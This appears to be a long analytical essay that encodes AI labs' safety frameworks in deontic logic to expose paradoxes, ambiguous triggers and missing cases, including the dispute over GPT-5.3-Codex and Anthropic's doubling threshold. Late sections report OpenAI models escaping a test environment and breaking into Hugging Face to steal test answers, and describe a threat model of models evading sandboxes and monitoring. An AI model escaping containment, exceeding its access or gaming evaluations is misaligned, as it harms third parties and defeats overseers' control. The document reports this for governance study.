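### Obligation as part of the logic

Deontic logic builds obligation and permission into the formal language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) defines the field as the study of how notions such as "permissible", "obligatory" and "forbidden" affect what follows from what. Ought(p) means that p ought to be the case. May(p) means that p is permissible, which is equivalent to ¬Ought(¬p).

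The best-known system, Standard Deontic Logic, defines these operators using ideal scenarios, in which everyone does everything they should. Ought(p) is true if p holds in every ideal scenario. The actual scenario need not be ideal, so Ought(B) and ¬B can both be true, as when someone breaks a promise. The system also assumes that at least one ideal scenario exists, so Ought(p) and Ought(¬p) can never both be true.

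This simple picture has odd consequences. If p is true in a scenario, "p or q" is also true for any q, so Ought(p) implies Ought(p ∨ q). In 1941 the legal philosopher Alf Ross pointed out that, by this reasoning, a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. Likewise, a company that ought to secure its model weights ought to secure them or publish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* groups Ross's paradox with other puzzles about the principle that whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory.

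Ross's paradox does not make the solver's answers wrong, since the original duty stays in force and publishing the weights would still break it. The danger is that people could misread the output. An executive who saw only the derived sentence would think the company had a choice.

A harder puzzle comes from Roderick Chisholm, who wrote in 1963 about contrary-to-duty obligations. van der Torre and Tan define these as obligations that are in force only if someone has violated another obligation. Safety policies need them, because a company should know in advance what to do after a failure. Suppose a policy has three rules and the company has already broken the first:

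1. The company ought to have safeguards in place when it releases the model.
2. It ought to be that, if safeguards are in place at release, the company does not withdraw the model.
3. If safeguards are not in place at release, the company ought to withdraw the model.
4. The company released the model without safeguards.

All four statements could be true together, and none seems to follow from the others. Let G mean "safeguards are in place at release" and W "the company withdraws the model". A literal encoding is:

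1. Ought(G)
2. Ought(G → ¬W)
3. ¬G → Ought(W)
4. ¬G

Lines 1 and 2 imply that every ideal scenario has safeguards and no withdrawal, which gives Ought(¬W). Lines 3 and 4 give Ought(W). So the company both ought and ought not to withdraw the model. Standard Deontic Logic treats this as a contradiction, even though anyone at the company could see that it should withdraw the model.

Lines 2 and 3 have different forms, so an encoder might try to make them match. One option is to rewrite line 2 as G → Ought(¬W). This removes the contradiction, but line 4 now makes line 2 vacuously true, whatever duty it states. The other option is to rewrite line 3 as Ought(¬G → W). This follows from line 1 by the principle behind Ross's paradox, and the encoder can no longer derive the duty to withdraw. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* notes that in many systems the sentences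 turn out either inconsistent or not independent of one another.

For checking a policy, the first rewrite is often good enough. A solver explores scenarios with and without safeguards, so line 4 holds in only some of them, and line 2 still has an effect in the others. Philosophers have looked for more faithful repairs. One is a two-place operator, Ought(W | ¬G), which means that the company withdraws the model in the best of the scenarios where safeguards were missing. Those scenarios need not be ideal, so the duty to withdraw doesn't contradict what holds in ideal ones.

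Another repair uses temporal logic to separate the duties by time, so that the duty to have safeguards applies before release and the duty to withdraw applies afterwards. This fails when both duties concern the same act, as in the "gentle murder" puzzle, where nobody should murder, but anyone who does should do it gently. A policy might similarly forbid a company to release a model without safeguards, but require that any such release reach as few users as possible. A small release without safeguards would break the first rule and satisfy the second at the same moment. The two-place operator and a separate breach predicate for each rule can both handle that case.

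### Exceptions and defaults

In ordinary logic, adding a premise never cancels an earlier conclusion, but exceptions in policies often do. For example, Google's policy is to conduct a critical capability assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. A footnote allows it to skip the assessment for low-risk deployments, such as those to a few trusted testers, if the appropriate governance function finds that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a danger threshold.

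If an encoder writes the rule and the footnote as two separate formulas, the first still demands an assessment in every case. The encoder can instead build the exception into the rule. Let F mean "this is the model's first external deployment", L "the deployment is low-risk" and A "the governance function has made the required finding". The rule becomes:

(F ∧ ¬(L ∧ A)) → Ought(assessment)

This works well for one footnote, but when a dozen exceptions are scattered through a document, the formula no longer resembles any sentence in the source, so a reader cannot compare the two.

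Default logic states rules separately from their exceptions. A default rule supports a conclusion unless other information blocks it, so the duty to assess no longer follows once we learn that the deployment is low-risk and that the governance function has made its finding. Defeasible logic works similarly and lets the encoder state, for each pair of conflicting rules, which one prevails. XACML's combining algorithms also resolve conflicts between rules, but they don't set precedence pair by pair.

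Lawyers and programmers have used such methods on statutes for decades. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translated a large part of the 1981 Act into rules a computer could run. Under the Act's first rule, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if a parent was a citizen or was settled there. The next rule covers newborn babies found abandoned, whose parents may be unknown. The law treats such a baby as born in the country to a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise.

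The program can represent that "unless" through negation as failure. It tries to prove the contrary and, if it fails, treats the contrary as false. If evidence later shows the baby was born abroad, the program no longer reaches the original conclusion.

This treatment suits the abandoned baby, because Parliament chose what to presume when the facts are unknown. In a safety framework it could be dangerous. Suppose a company may release any model that has not reached a threshold, and nobody has tested the latest one. A program that uses negation as failure can't prove that the model has reached the threshold, so it clears the model for release. Google's wording avoids this result because it treats risk as acceptable where an assessment "indicates" that the model has reached no threshold, which presupposes an assessment. An encoder can safely use defaults for exceptions that the text states,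 but should not use them to fill in missing facts about danger. A solver that searches for satisfying scenarios considers both possibilities when nobody has determined whether the model has reached the threshold.

Catala, a programming language for law, makes exceptions its central feature. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), who introduced it in *Catala*, place each piece of code beside the article of law that it translates, so a lawyer can check the two together. A rule consists of a general case and any number of exceptions, and Catala evaluates it as follows:

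- If exactly one exception applies, its result replaces the general case.
- If no exception applies, the general case gives the result, provided that its own condition holds.
- If no exception applies and the general condition fails, the rule gives no result.
- If two exceptions apply and neither has priority, the program stops with an error.

The last two outcomes correspond to a gap and a conflict. Unlike a deny-overrides rule, Catala does not resolve conflicts that the drafters never considered.

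Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko encoded the French rules on family benefits in this way and found a mistake in the official program. The law exempts one-child families in France's overseas territories from an income cap, but the program left out this exemption. Its maintainers fixed the mistake after learning of it.

### How firm each promise is

Whether a sentence is marked as an obligation, a plan or a goal often depends on one verb. Anthropic and Google both mix firm and soft wording, sometimes in the same sentence.

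| Wording | Company | Type | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "will promptly notify the Board" | Anthropic | Obligation | Failing to notify the Board promptly |
| "aim to share relevant information" with governments | Google | Goal | At most, failing to try |
| "expect to continuously meet the criteria" for a strong safety argument | Anthropic | Plan | Nothing, though the forecast could prove wrong |
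| "may also consider disclosing information" to other organisations | Google | Permission | Nothing |

Google says it "aim[s] to" share information with governments if it assesses that a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. It limits this to cases where sharing would help safety. A solver can check whether Google could keep this commitment without telling any government about such a model. Google could, because trying to share information does not guarantee sharing it. If the commitment said "will" instead, Google could keep it without telling a government only where sharing would not help safety.

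Soft wording can be honest. Anthropic explains that it cannot guarantee results against attackers who keep adapting, so it might not be able to keep a firm promise about them. The logical version of a commitment should be neither stronger nor weaker than the original.

The verb alone does not always determine a statement's type. For example, "will" expresses a prediction when Anthropic writes that it "will likely analyze similar models collectively", but it helps define a category when Google writes that a model "will be deemed" acceptable. In a footnote on low-risk deployments, Google writes that an assessment "may not be conducted". On its own, that phrase could be a ban on assessments, but the rest of the sentence shows that Google means it may skip them.

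Anthropic also promises to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap and report whether it achieves the goals there, but it describes the goals themselves as "not hard commitments". It can therefore miss a goal without breaking a promise, as long as it reports the miss.

Anthropic makes a similar promise about the safeguards described in its Risk Reports. It will keep its future practices in line with the description *or* track and report noteworthy changes and deviations. Let K mean "practices match the description" and T mean "Anthropic tracks and reports noteworthy changes and deviations". The promise is then Ought(K ∨ T). A stricter policy could have made K the duty and T a contrary-to-duty fallback.

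| What happens | Anthropic's either-or promise | Duty with a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Practices match the description | Kept | Kept |
| Practices change, and Anthropic reports it | Kept | Duty broken, fallback met |
| Practices change, and Anthropic does not report a noteworthy change | Broken | Both broken |

The difference is in the middle row. Under the actual wording, Anthropic can weaken a safeguard, report the change and still comply with this promise. It will generally report the change in a later Risk Report, so outsiders may learn of it months afterwards. If a change is not noteworthy, Anthropic does not have to report it, and T is vacuously true. The policy also provides some restraint, since Anthropic "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that ongoing changes do not significantly increase risk.

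Ross's paradox also applies here, because Ought(K ∨ T) would follow from a strict duty to keep practices unchanged. The formula alone therefore does not show that Anthropic has a choice. The encoder has to add May(¬K ∧ T), which states that Anthropic may change its practices if it reports the change.

Elsewhere in the RSP, Anthropic writes that it "will maintain or improve on" its current protections against chemical and biological misuse. The sentence reads like a strict duty, but in a footnote Anthropic describes the whole column containing it as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, with no "separate or additional plans". Anyone encoding the sentence must decide whether it binds Anthropic by itself or only as far as its source does. On the second reading, that source could be the either-or promise.

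### One threshold from Google DeepMind's framework

Encoding a single row of Google's framework involves most of these decisions. The encoding below is a demonstration that Google has not published or endorsed. It uses version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, which is the newest edition on Google DeepMind's list. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) still described that version as the latest in late September, and there appears to be no later edition.

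The row defines a threshold called Cyber uplift level 1. A model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is the help that a model gives an attacker. For such models Google recommends Security Level 2+, a standard meant to protect the weights from insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. A separate part of the framework sets out when the risk from such a model is acceptable. Five predicates cover the main conditions:

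- C: Google's assessment indicates that the model has reached Cyber uplift level 1.
- L: the weights have Security Level 2+ protection.
- A: Google otherwise assesses that their security is adequate.
- M: Google assesses that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk from deployment to an acceptable level.
- G: the appropriate governance function has determined that the remaining risk is acceptable.

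The rules then become:

(C ∧ (L ∨ A)) → acceptable for further development

(C ∧ (L ∨ A) ∧ M) → acceptable for external deployment

(C ∧ ¬G) → Ought(no external deployment)

The third rule comes from a present-tense statement that external deployments "take place only after" the governance function's decision. Treating this statement as an obligation is an interpretive choice, but it is easy to defend.

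If asked whether a model at this threshold can be acceptable for further development without Security Level 2+, the solver returns a scenario in which L is false and A is true. Google clearly intended to allow this, since it calls the level "recommended" and lists grounds for accepting something else. But this means the level binds Google only when Google does not judge other security adequate. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new edition, criticizes the reliance on internal judgment.

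A larger difficulty is that Google states that risk is acceptable *if* the conditions hold, but not that it is acceptable *only if* they hold. The first rule therefore gives no result when C is true and both L and A are false. Most readers would assume "only if", and the phrase "only after" supports that reading for external deployment, but the framework has no equivalent sentence for further development. A glossary entry states that the remaining risk "should be brought within the acceptable levels", without specifying what happens to development in the meantime.

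The text leaves several other choices to the encoder:

| Words in the framework | What the encoder must decide |
|---|---|
| "sufficient uplift", "severe scale" | Whether to use one judgment predicate or several, since the glossary defines neither phrase |
| "has been reached" | Whether C describes the model's real abilities or Google's assessment of them |
| "benefits of the open release" outweigh the risks | Whether this is an example of adequate security or a third way to meet the security condition |
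| "the appropriate governance function" | Which body decides, and whether M can be true while G is false |
| "including a safety case" | Whether that body must accept the safety case or only have one before it |
| "model" | Whether C applies to one version or to every version from the same training run |

A footnote specifies that Google measures additional harm against a world without generative AI, which an encoder who copied only the row would miss. Rijo found a smaller discrepancy between the document's change log and its body. The change log refers to tracked capability levels, in the plural, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the body defines only one.

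The encoding also needs a separate predicate for the alert threshold, which Google sets slightly below each critical level as an early warning. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google must assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response plan. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, records that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level. If an encoder used one predicate for both thresholds, the solver would apply the acceptance rules for Cyber uplift level 1 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though Google had placed it below that level.

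## Finding triggers that can be read in more than one way

When an encoder records every interpretive choice, as in the Google example, many of the alternatives make no practical difference, but a few determine whether a company has to act. If a model meets a trigger under one reading but not another, the company and its critics can sincerely disagree about whether the company kept its promise. OpenAI and a watchdog group had this kind of disagreement in February 2026.

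### Ambiguity and vagueness

Wording is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct readings, and vague if it has one reading with unclear borderline cases. The phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems" in OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold is vague because readers agree on what it means but not on how many systems count as "many".

Putting a number in a policy removes vagueness but can leave ambiguity. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a rule xAI published in August 2025 against deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. The disagreement was over whether the rule covered every model or only general-purpose ones, not over the score.

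A vague phrase can still give a clear answer in a particular case. Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%, an increase that is hard to call immaterial. But when the Midas Project, the watchdog group Gallagher writes for, asked about new evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. This reply shifted the argument from the vague phrase to the word "model", which can mean one version or a whole family. Google later added that it had carried out further evaluations.

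Drafters can resolve an ambiguity by choosing one reading and writing it down. To deal with vagueness, they have to set a cutoff or name the person who will judge borderline cases.

### Asking for a case that separates the readings

In a 1957 *Yale Law Journal* article, *Symbolic Logic: A Razor-Edged Tool for Drafting and Interpreting Legal Documents*, the legal scholar Layman Allen proposed using logic to expose ambiguity. He argued that much of the litigation over statutes, contracts and wills comes from unintended ambiguities, and that elementary logic could remove many of them. He accepted that drafters sometimes leave a point open on purpose. His targets included small connecting words such as "if", which people often use to mean "if and only if". Google's acceptance rules have this problem because they use "if" where most readers would expect "only if".

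Allen's method relied on a person to see why the difference between two formulas mattered. A solver can find a case in which it matters:

1. Write each reading as a statement of exactly when the duty is in force. Call the results D₁ and D₂.
2. Add the background facts that both sides accept.
3. Ask for a scenario in which one duty is in force and the other is not: (D₁ ∧ ¬D₂) ∨ (¬D₁ ∧ D₂).

If the solver finds a scenario in which the two readings differ in what the company must do, the drafter has a concrete question to answer. If no such scenario exists, nobody needs to argue about the readings. Margrave's change-impact analysis makes the same comparison between two versions of a policy, but here both formulas come from a single version.

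### A row in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's table of capability thresholds has columns for the definition of each capability, the associated risk, and the safeguards. In the row for High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and adds no other condition.

The risk column describes two dangers. One is that attackers could automate and scale up existing kinds of attack. The other arises "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. A model with both capabilities might get past the sandboxes and monitoring that constrain it, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk.

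A reader can take that passage as explaining the safeguards or as limiting them. Three predicates are enough to encode both readings. As with the Google example, the encoding is a demonstration, and the company has not endorsed it.

- H: the model has High cyber capability.
- A: the model has long-range autonomy.
- I: OpenAI deploys the model internally on a large scale.

On the unconditional reading, High capability is enough to require the safeguards. On the joint reading, the model must also have long-range autonomy:

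D₁ ↔ (H ∧ I)

D₂ ↔ (H ∧ A ∧ I)

The encoder has to use ↔ here. With a plain →, the second formula would leave open what happens when a model lacks autonomy, so it would never contradict the first.

If I is false, neither reading requires anything. If I is true, there are four cases:

| H | A | Unconditional reading | Joint reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | safeguards due | safeguards due |
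| true | false | safeguards due | nothing due |
| false | true | nothing due | nothing due |
| false | false | nothing due | nothing due |

The readings give the same result in seven of the eight scenarios. The solver returns the one where they differ, H ∧ I ∧ ¬A, in which a company begins widely using a model internally that has High cyber capability but no long-range autonomy.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

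On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model that, by OpenAI's own account, fitted that scenario. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with it, describes it as the first launch OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI was also using the model internally and did not yet have evidence that the model had long-range autonomy.

The choice of reading mattered because OpenAI would have struggled to meet the duty. It was monitoring internal use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that this did not prevent harm in the way a safeguards report on internal deployment would require.

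OpenAI wrote in a note that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had intended to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

The Midas Project rejected that account and alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that after reading the documents "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project also argued that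 if the rules had been unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

No public ruling appears to have followed. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a question before a model ships, and that the law caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

There is good evidence that OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity afterwards. Zach Stein-Perlman noticed it in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary he published in April 2025, the same day as the framework. He wrote that High cyber capability "probably" triggers the misalignment safeguards, and explained in a footnote that they might apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy. He is a severe critic of OpenAI and had no reason to prepare an excuse for the company.

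The text is ambiguous, but the layout of OpenAI's table favours the unconditional reading. The first column lists triggers, the last lists duties, and the one between them explains what could go wrong. If phrases in that middle column limited the duties, other rows would gain odd conditions too. For example, OpenAI would owe security controls for a model with High biological capability only if the model actually made terrorist attacks much more likely. The purpose of the safeguards supports the joint reading, because the danger they address requires both capabilities.

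Stein-Perlman spotted the problem without a solver. A solver would have turned his "probably" into a yes-or-no question about a particular kind of model. OpenAI had almost ten months to answer that question before it released a model of that kind.

### How OpenAI handled its uncertainty

OpenAI was unsure about both capabilities, but it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having only one of them. On cyber capability, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached High but could not rule this out, so it treated the model as High. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was more definite in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". On autonomy, OpenAI had no evidence that the model possessed the capability, and it treated the model as lacking it.

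The joint reading therefore contains a second ambiguity, like the one over Astra's cyber capability. OpenAI might be required to have the safeguards only once it has found long-range autonomy, or it might be required to have them until it has ruled long-range autonomy out. The two versions impose different requirements when OpenAI has done neither.

It is debatable whether that was the case in February. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that experts inside the company had used their judgment to confirm the results of these tests. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks unaided.

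The technical results in the system card don't settle the question either. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the harder, multi-stage attack scenarios from Irregular, a security lab.

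Under OpenAI's definitions, a model reaches High in cybersecurity (H) if it can automate cyber operations from end to end against reasonably hardened targets (E) or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities (V), so H is E ∨ V. A model that satisfies E seems to have long-range autonomy (A) almost by definition, because it can carry out a whole attack by itself. If the encoder adds E → A as a background fact, the solver still finds a scenario in which the two main readings give different results, but only for models that reach High through V alone.

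OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out E for GPT-5.3-Codex. Given E → A, ruling out long-range autonomy would also have ruled out E, so OpenAI had not ruled out long-range autonomy either. The safeguards were therefore required under the more cautious version of OpenAI's own reading.

OpenAI could reject the premise by arguing, for example, that a model can automate a short attack without being able to sustain a long one. But it would then have to explain how its two definitions fit together.

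Later events made the original ambiguity less important. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI treated as High, and the other was a more capable unreleased model. The models reportedly operated on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that this was clearly long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

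If H and A are both true, the two main readings agree. The remaining disputes are over which safeguards OpenAI had in place and whether I is true, since a model being tested may not count as deployed on a large scale.

OpenAI has since adopted at least one rule that avoids the autonomy question. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring. The disputed row of the Preparedness Framework appears unchanged since OpenAI published it in April 2025.

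### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic has twice reworded its threshold for AI systems that automate AI research this year, because the threshold's meaning was unclear or did not match what the company intended. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that probably has to do with the automation of research.

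Anthropic tests for the second situation by asking whether the rate of progress has doubled, and explains in a footnote what doubling means. If an ordinary year brings 3 times as much computing power and algorithms that are 3 times as efficient, the combined gain is 9×. At double the rate, one year brings two ordinary years of progress, or 9 × 9 = 81×.

Without the footnote, a reader might take double the rate to mean 2 × 9 = 18× a year rather than 9 × 9 = 81×. A solver that handles numbers could distinguish the two readings using any yearly rate between these values, such as 40×, which meets the first threshold but not the second.

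These figures also show that the test is demanding. Suppose AI doubled the rate of algorithmic progress and changed nothing else. In a year, algorithms would become 9 times as efficient and computing power would still triple, for a total of 27×. That is one and a half ordinary years of progress, so the threshold would not be met. With computing power still tripling, reaching 81× would require three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one year.

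The harder problem was deciding what to compare progress with. In the version of April 2026, Anthropic compared it with the rate it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions" to research. In July Anthropic added a second comparison, with the fastest rate it had observed without such contributions over at least three generations of models. Three numbers capture the difference:

- p: the factor by which AI improves in a year, as Anthropic observes or expects it.
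- w: the factor Anthropic would expect for the same year without significant help from AI.
- f: the fastest yearly factor that Anthropic observed over an extended period without such help.

Doubling a rate means squaring the yearly factor, so the two versions of the test are:

April: p ≥ w²

July: p ≥ w² ∧ p ≥ f²

Here are three invented situations, each with the policy's 9× as the fastest earlier rate:

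| Situation | p | w | f | April test | July test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is steady but would have halved without AI | 9 | 3 | 9 | met (9 ≥ 9) | not met (9 < 81) |
| Progress is slowing but would be far slower without AI | 6 | 2 | 9 | met (6 ≥ 4) | not met (6 < 81) |
| Progress has more than doubled | 90 | 9 | 9 | met (90 ≥ 81) | met (90 ≥ 81) |

The first two rows show the case that led to the July revision. Research gets harder, so human researchers alone would make less progress each year, but AI tools make up for some or all of the loss. Progress is at least twice what it would be without AI, so it meets the April test. But the threshold is supposed to detect dramatic acceleration, and progress has not sped up.

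The April text also required it to be plausible that AI was substantially responsible for the doubling, in such a way that continuing the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration". That might have excluded this case, but "could" is a weak word, and a reader could take "acceleration" to mean either faster than in the past or faster than without AI. The policy therefore supported both answers.

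Anthropic answered the question in its July changelog, saying that it would not consider the threshold crossed, because progress might well continue at the same pace if other factors kept slowing research as fast as AI sped it up. The threshold is meant to detect the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster. Anthropic also strengthened "could lead" to "seems likely to lead", and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

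The new wording matches Anthropic's stated purpose better, and it also makes the threshold harder to cross. Any situation that meets the July test would have met the April one. The mandatory external review and the promises to delay development depend on this threshold. In the first row of the table, AI accounts for half of all progress, but the doubling test would trigger none of these duties. They could still arise if Anthropic's models became able to replace its research staff.

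### Readings that nobody has encoded

Anthropic used discussion, not a formal test, to identify the case of steady progress. A solver could have produced the same case, but someone would first have had to write down a second baseline to compare with the first, because the test only compares the readings it is given.

People can easily miss ambiguous triggers, as the OpenAI dispute shows. Both sides argued about one row of one table, but the framework contains at least two more passages on the same subject. One is in a separate table, which lists a "potential response" to long-range autonomy. OpenAI would require a safeguards report on misalignment if a model has High or Critical capability in *any* tracked category. If a model with long-range autonomy reached High in biology but not in cybersecurity, this passage would seem to require a report, while the High cyber row would not apply on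 either of its readings. The word "potential" makes it unclear whether the passage creates a duty.

Stein-Perlman points to the other passage, where "Lack of Autonomous Capability" is one of the claims OpenAI can use to show that a model is safe from misalignment. This suggests that OpenAI must make a safety case for every High cyber model in wide internal use, and that it can do so by showing that the model is not autonomous. On this reading, OpenAI could have released GPT-5.3-Codex without stronger monitoring, but it would have had to set out and defend its evidence on autonomy, whereas on OpenAI's stated meaning it did not have to make a safety case.

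This reading explains why OpenAI could meet the duty by showing that a model lacks autonomy. Under the joint reading, the duty arises only for models with long-range autonomy, so a solver would find no scenario in which the duty is in force and this defence succeeds. The argument is strong but not conclusive, because OpenAI may have meant the defence for other capabilities that call for the same safeguards, or may use "autonomous" more broadly in that passage.

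Vague terms limit the method in a different way. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Someone has to judge what counts as significant help, but a solver can show how much the result depends on such judgments. The July doubling test, for instance, requires Anthropic to choose the date at which AI's contributions to research became "significant". If the fastest rate before that date was 9×, progress has to reach at least 81×. If a later date brought in a year of 12× progress, and Anthropic counted that as the sustained rate, the figure would rise to 144×.

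Some phrases are both ambiguous and vague. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and after the Hugging Face breach Johnston told Nolan that he could not tell whether the exploits in that attack were enough. The phrase might require an exploit at every level of severity, or it might mean that severity does not matter. The test can separate these readings with a model that finds only minor flaws, but it cannot determine how severe a flaw must be to reach the top level.

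When OpenAI judged in September that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, it paraphrased the requirement as finding and exploiting flaws "across many well-protected systems". The paraphrase is easier to read than the original, but it keeps the imprecise "many" and replaces "hardened" with "well-protected", which is no more exact.

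## Finding missing cases and triggers that can never apply

Even if every trigger in a policy is unambiguous, the triggers together may miss a situation the company will face. A trigger may also describe a situation that cannot arise. A solver can search for both faults, and engineers have run such searches on safety-critical software since the 1990s.

### The two checks

Suppose a policy has n rules with triggers T₁ to Tₙ, and let K stand for the background facts. The policy is complete if at least one trigger holds in every scenario that the facts allow:

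K → (T₁ ∨ T₂ ∨ … ∨ Tₙ)

The query has the same form as the search for a gap in the toy policy, with the background facts added:

K ∧ ¬T₁ ∧ ¬T₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬Tₙ

The reachability check tests, for each trigger Tᵢ, whether K ∧ Tᵢ has a solution. If it has none, the rule can never apply. Where only the first matching rule applies, as in a firewall, the query must also require every earlier trigger to be false, because an earlier rule can shadow a later one.

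Each background fact removes scenarios. Adding one can therefore close a gap or make a trigger unreachable, but it can't open a gap or make an unreachable trigger reachable. A false fact may hide a real gap and also make a working trigger look unreachable. If the facts contradict one another, no scenario is left, so the policy passes the completeness check trivially and every trigger looks unreachable. Checking first that K has a solution on its own rules out this case.

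### Missing cases in aircraft software

Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw (1996), of the US Naval Research Laboratory, describe a tool for checking software requirements in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*. Engineers write the requirements as tables. In a condition table, each row covers one or more modes of operation, and its entries give the conditions under which an output takes each of its possible values. The tool checks two properties of each row:

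- Coverage: c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₙ is true in every scenario, so some condition always holds.
- Disjointness: cᵢ ∧ cⱼ is false in every scenario for any two different conditions, so no two hold at once.

Coverage is the completeness check applied to a single row. Without disjointness, the table can require two different outputs at the same time.

Their teaching example is a system that adds coolant to a nuclear reactor when water pressure falls too low, unless an operator has overridden it. In the row for low pressure, the coolant should be on if "Overridden" is false and off if it is true. In a faulty version, a missing "not" makes both entries read "Overridden". The coverage formula is then Overridden ∨ Overridden, which is false whenever the operator has not overridden the system. The table therefore gives no instruction for low pressure without an override, the emergency the system exists to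 handle. When the operator has overridden the system, the table requires the coolant to be both on and off.

Heitmeyer and her colleagues then ran the tool on the requirements for the flight software of the A-7, a US Navy attack aircraft. It checked 36 condition tables with 98 rows and reported 19 errors. Two were false alarms, because the tool lacked a fact about the combined settings of two input devices. The other 17 were real, and all were missing cases.

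| What the tables left out | Errors |
|---|---|
| The third value of a variable called Slewing | 9 |
| Some submodes of a mode called GRTest | 4 |
| A steering phase, after a revision raised the number of phases from three to four | 3 |
| Situations that fell outside two conditions, partly about range | 1 |

A team of computer scientists at the laboratory, including Labaw, and a team of engineers who maintained the software had already reviewed the document, and both missed these errors. Heitmeyer and colleagues explain that a reviewer can spot overlapping conditions by reading the row, but must know every value a variable can take to notice a missing case. The document listed those values elsewhere or not at all.

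Readers of a safety framework have the same difficulty, because companies rarely list every state that a model or an assessment can be in. The most common A-7 error was forgetting a third value, and OpenAI's undecided position on Astra in August 2026 resembles such a value. A policy with one rule for models found to be above a threshold and another for models found to be below it would look complete, but it would not cover a model for which the company could make neither finding.

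In a second experiment, the tool checked three tables that define how the software moves between its 48 modes. It found 57 overlaps in 700 rows, although a few probably involved events that cannot happen. Many of the overlaps in the weapons table came from the prose documents on which the engineers had partly based the requirements. The researchers did not check these tables for coverage, because the mode is defined to stay the same when none of the listed events occurs.

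Both experiments together took 245 seconds of computing time. Checking by hand is far more expensive. *Tools for constructing requirements specifications* (Heitmeyer, Archer and colleagues, 2005) puts the cost of inspecting the tables for the shutdown system of Canada's Darlington nuclear plant at millions of dollars. Newer tools run similar checks with SMT solvers. *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements* (Menghi, Balai and colleagues, 2024) uses these solvers to check "if-then" tables of the kind engineers write in Simulink, a widely used design program.

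### Four million false alarms

The A-7 tool raised few false alarms, but researchers had more difficulty with TCAS II, a system that tracks nearby aircraft, warns airline pilots of possible collisions, and directs evasive action if a collision is imminent. Its requirements fill just over 400 pages. In 1996, Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson published definitions for checking such documents, which require that every state have a response to every possible input and that no input lead to two different responses. Heitmeyer and colleagues report that a tool built for the language of the TCAS II requirements found errors that an extensive manual review had missed.

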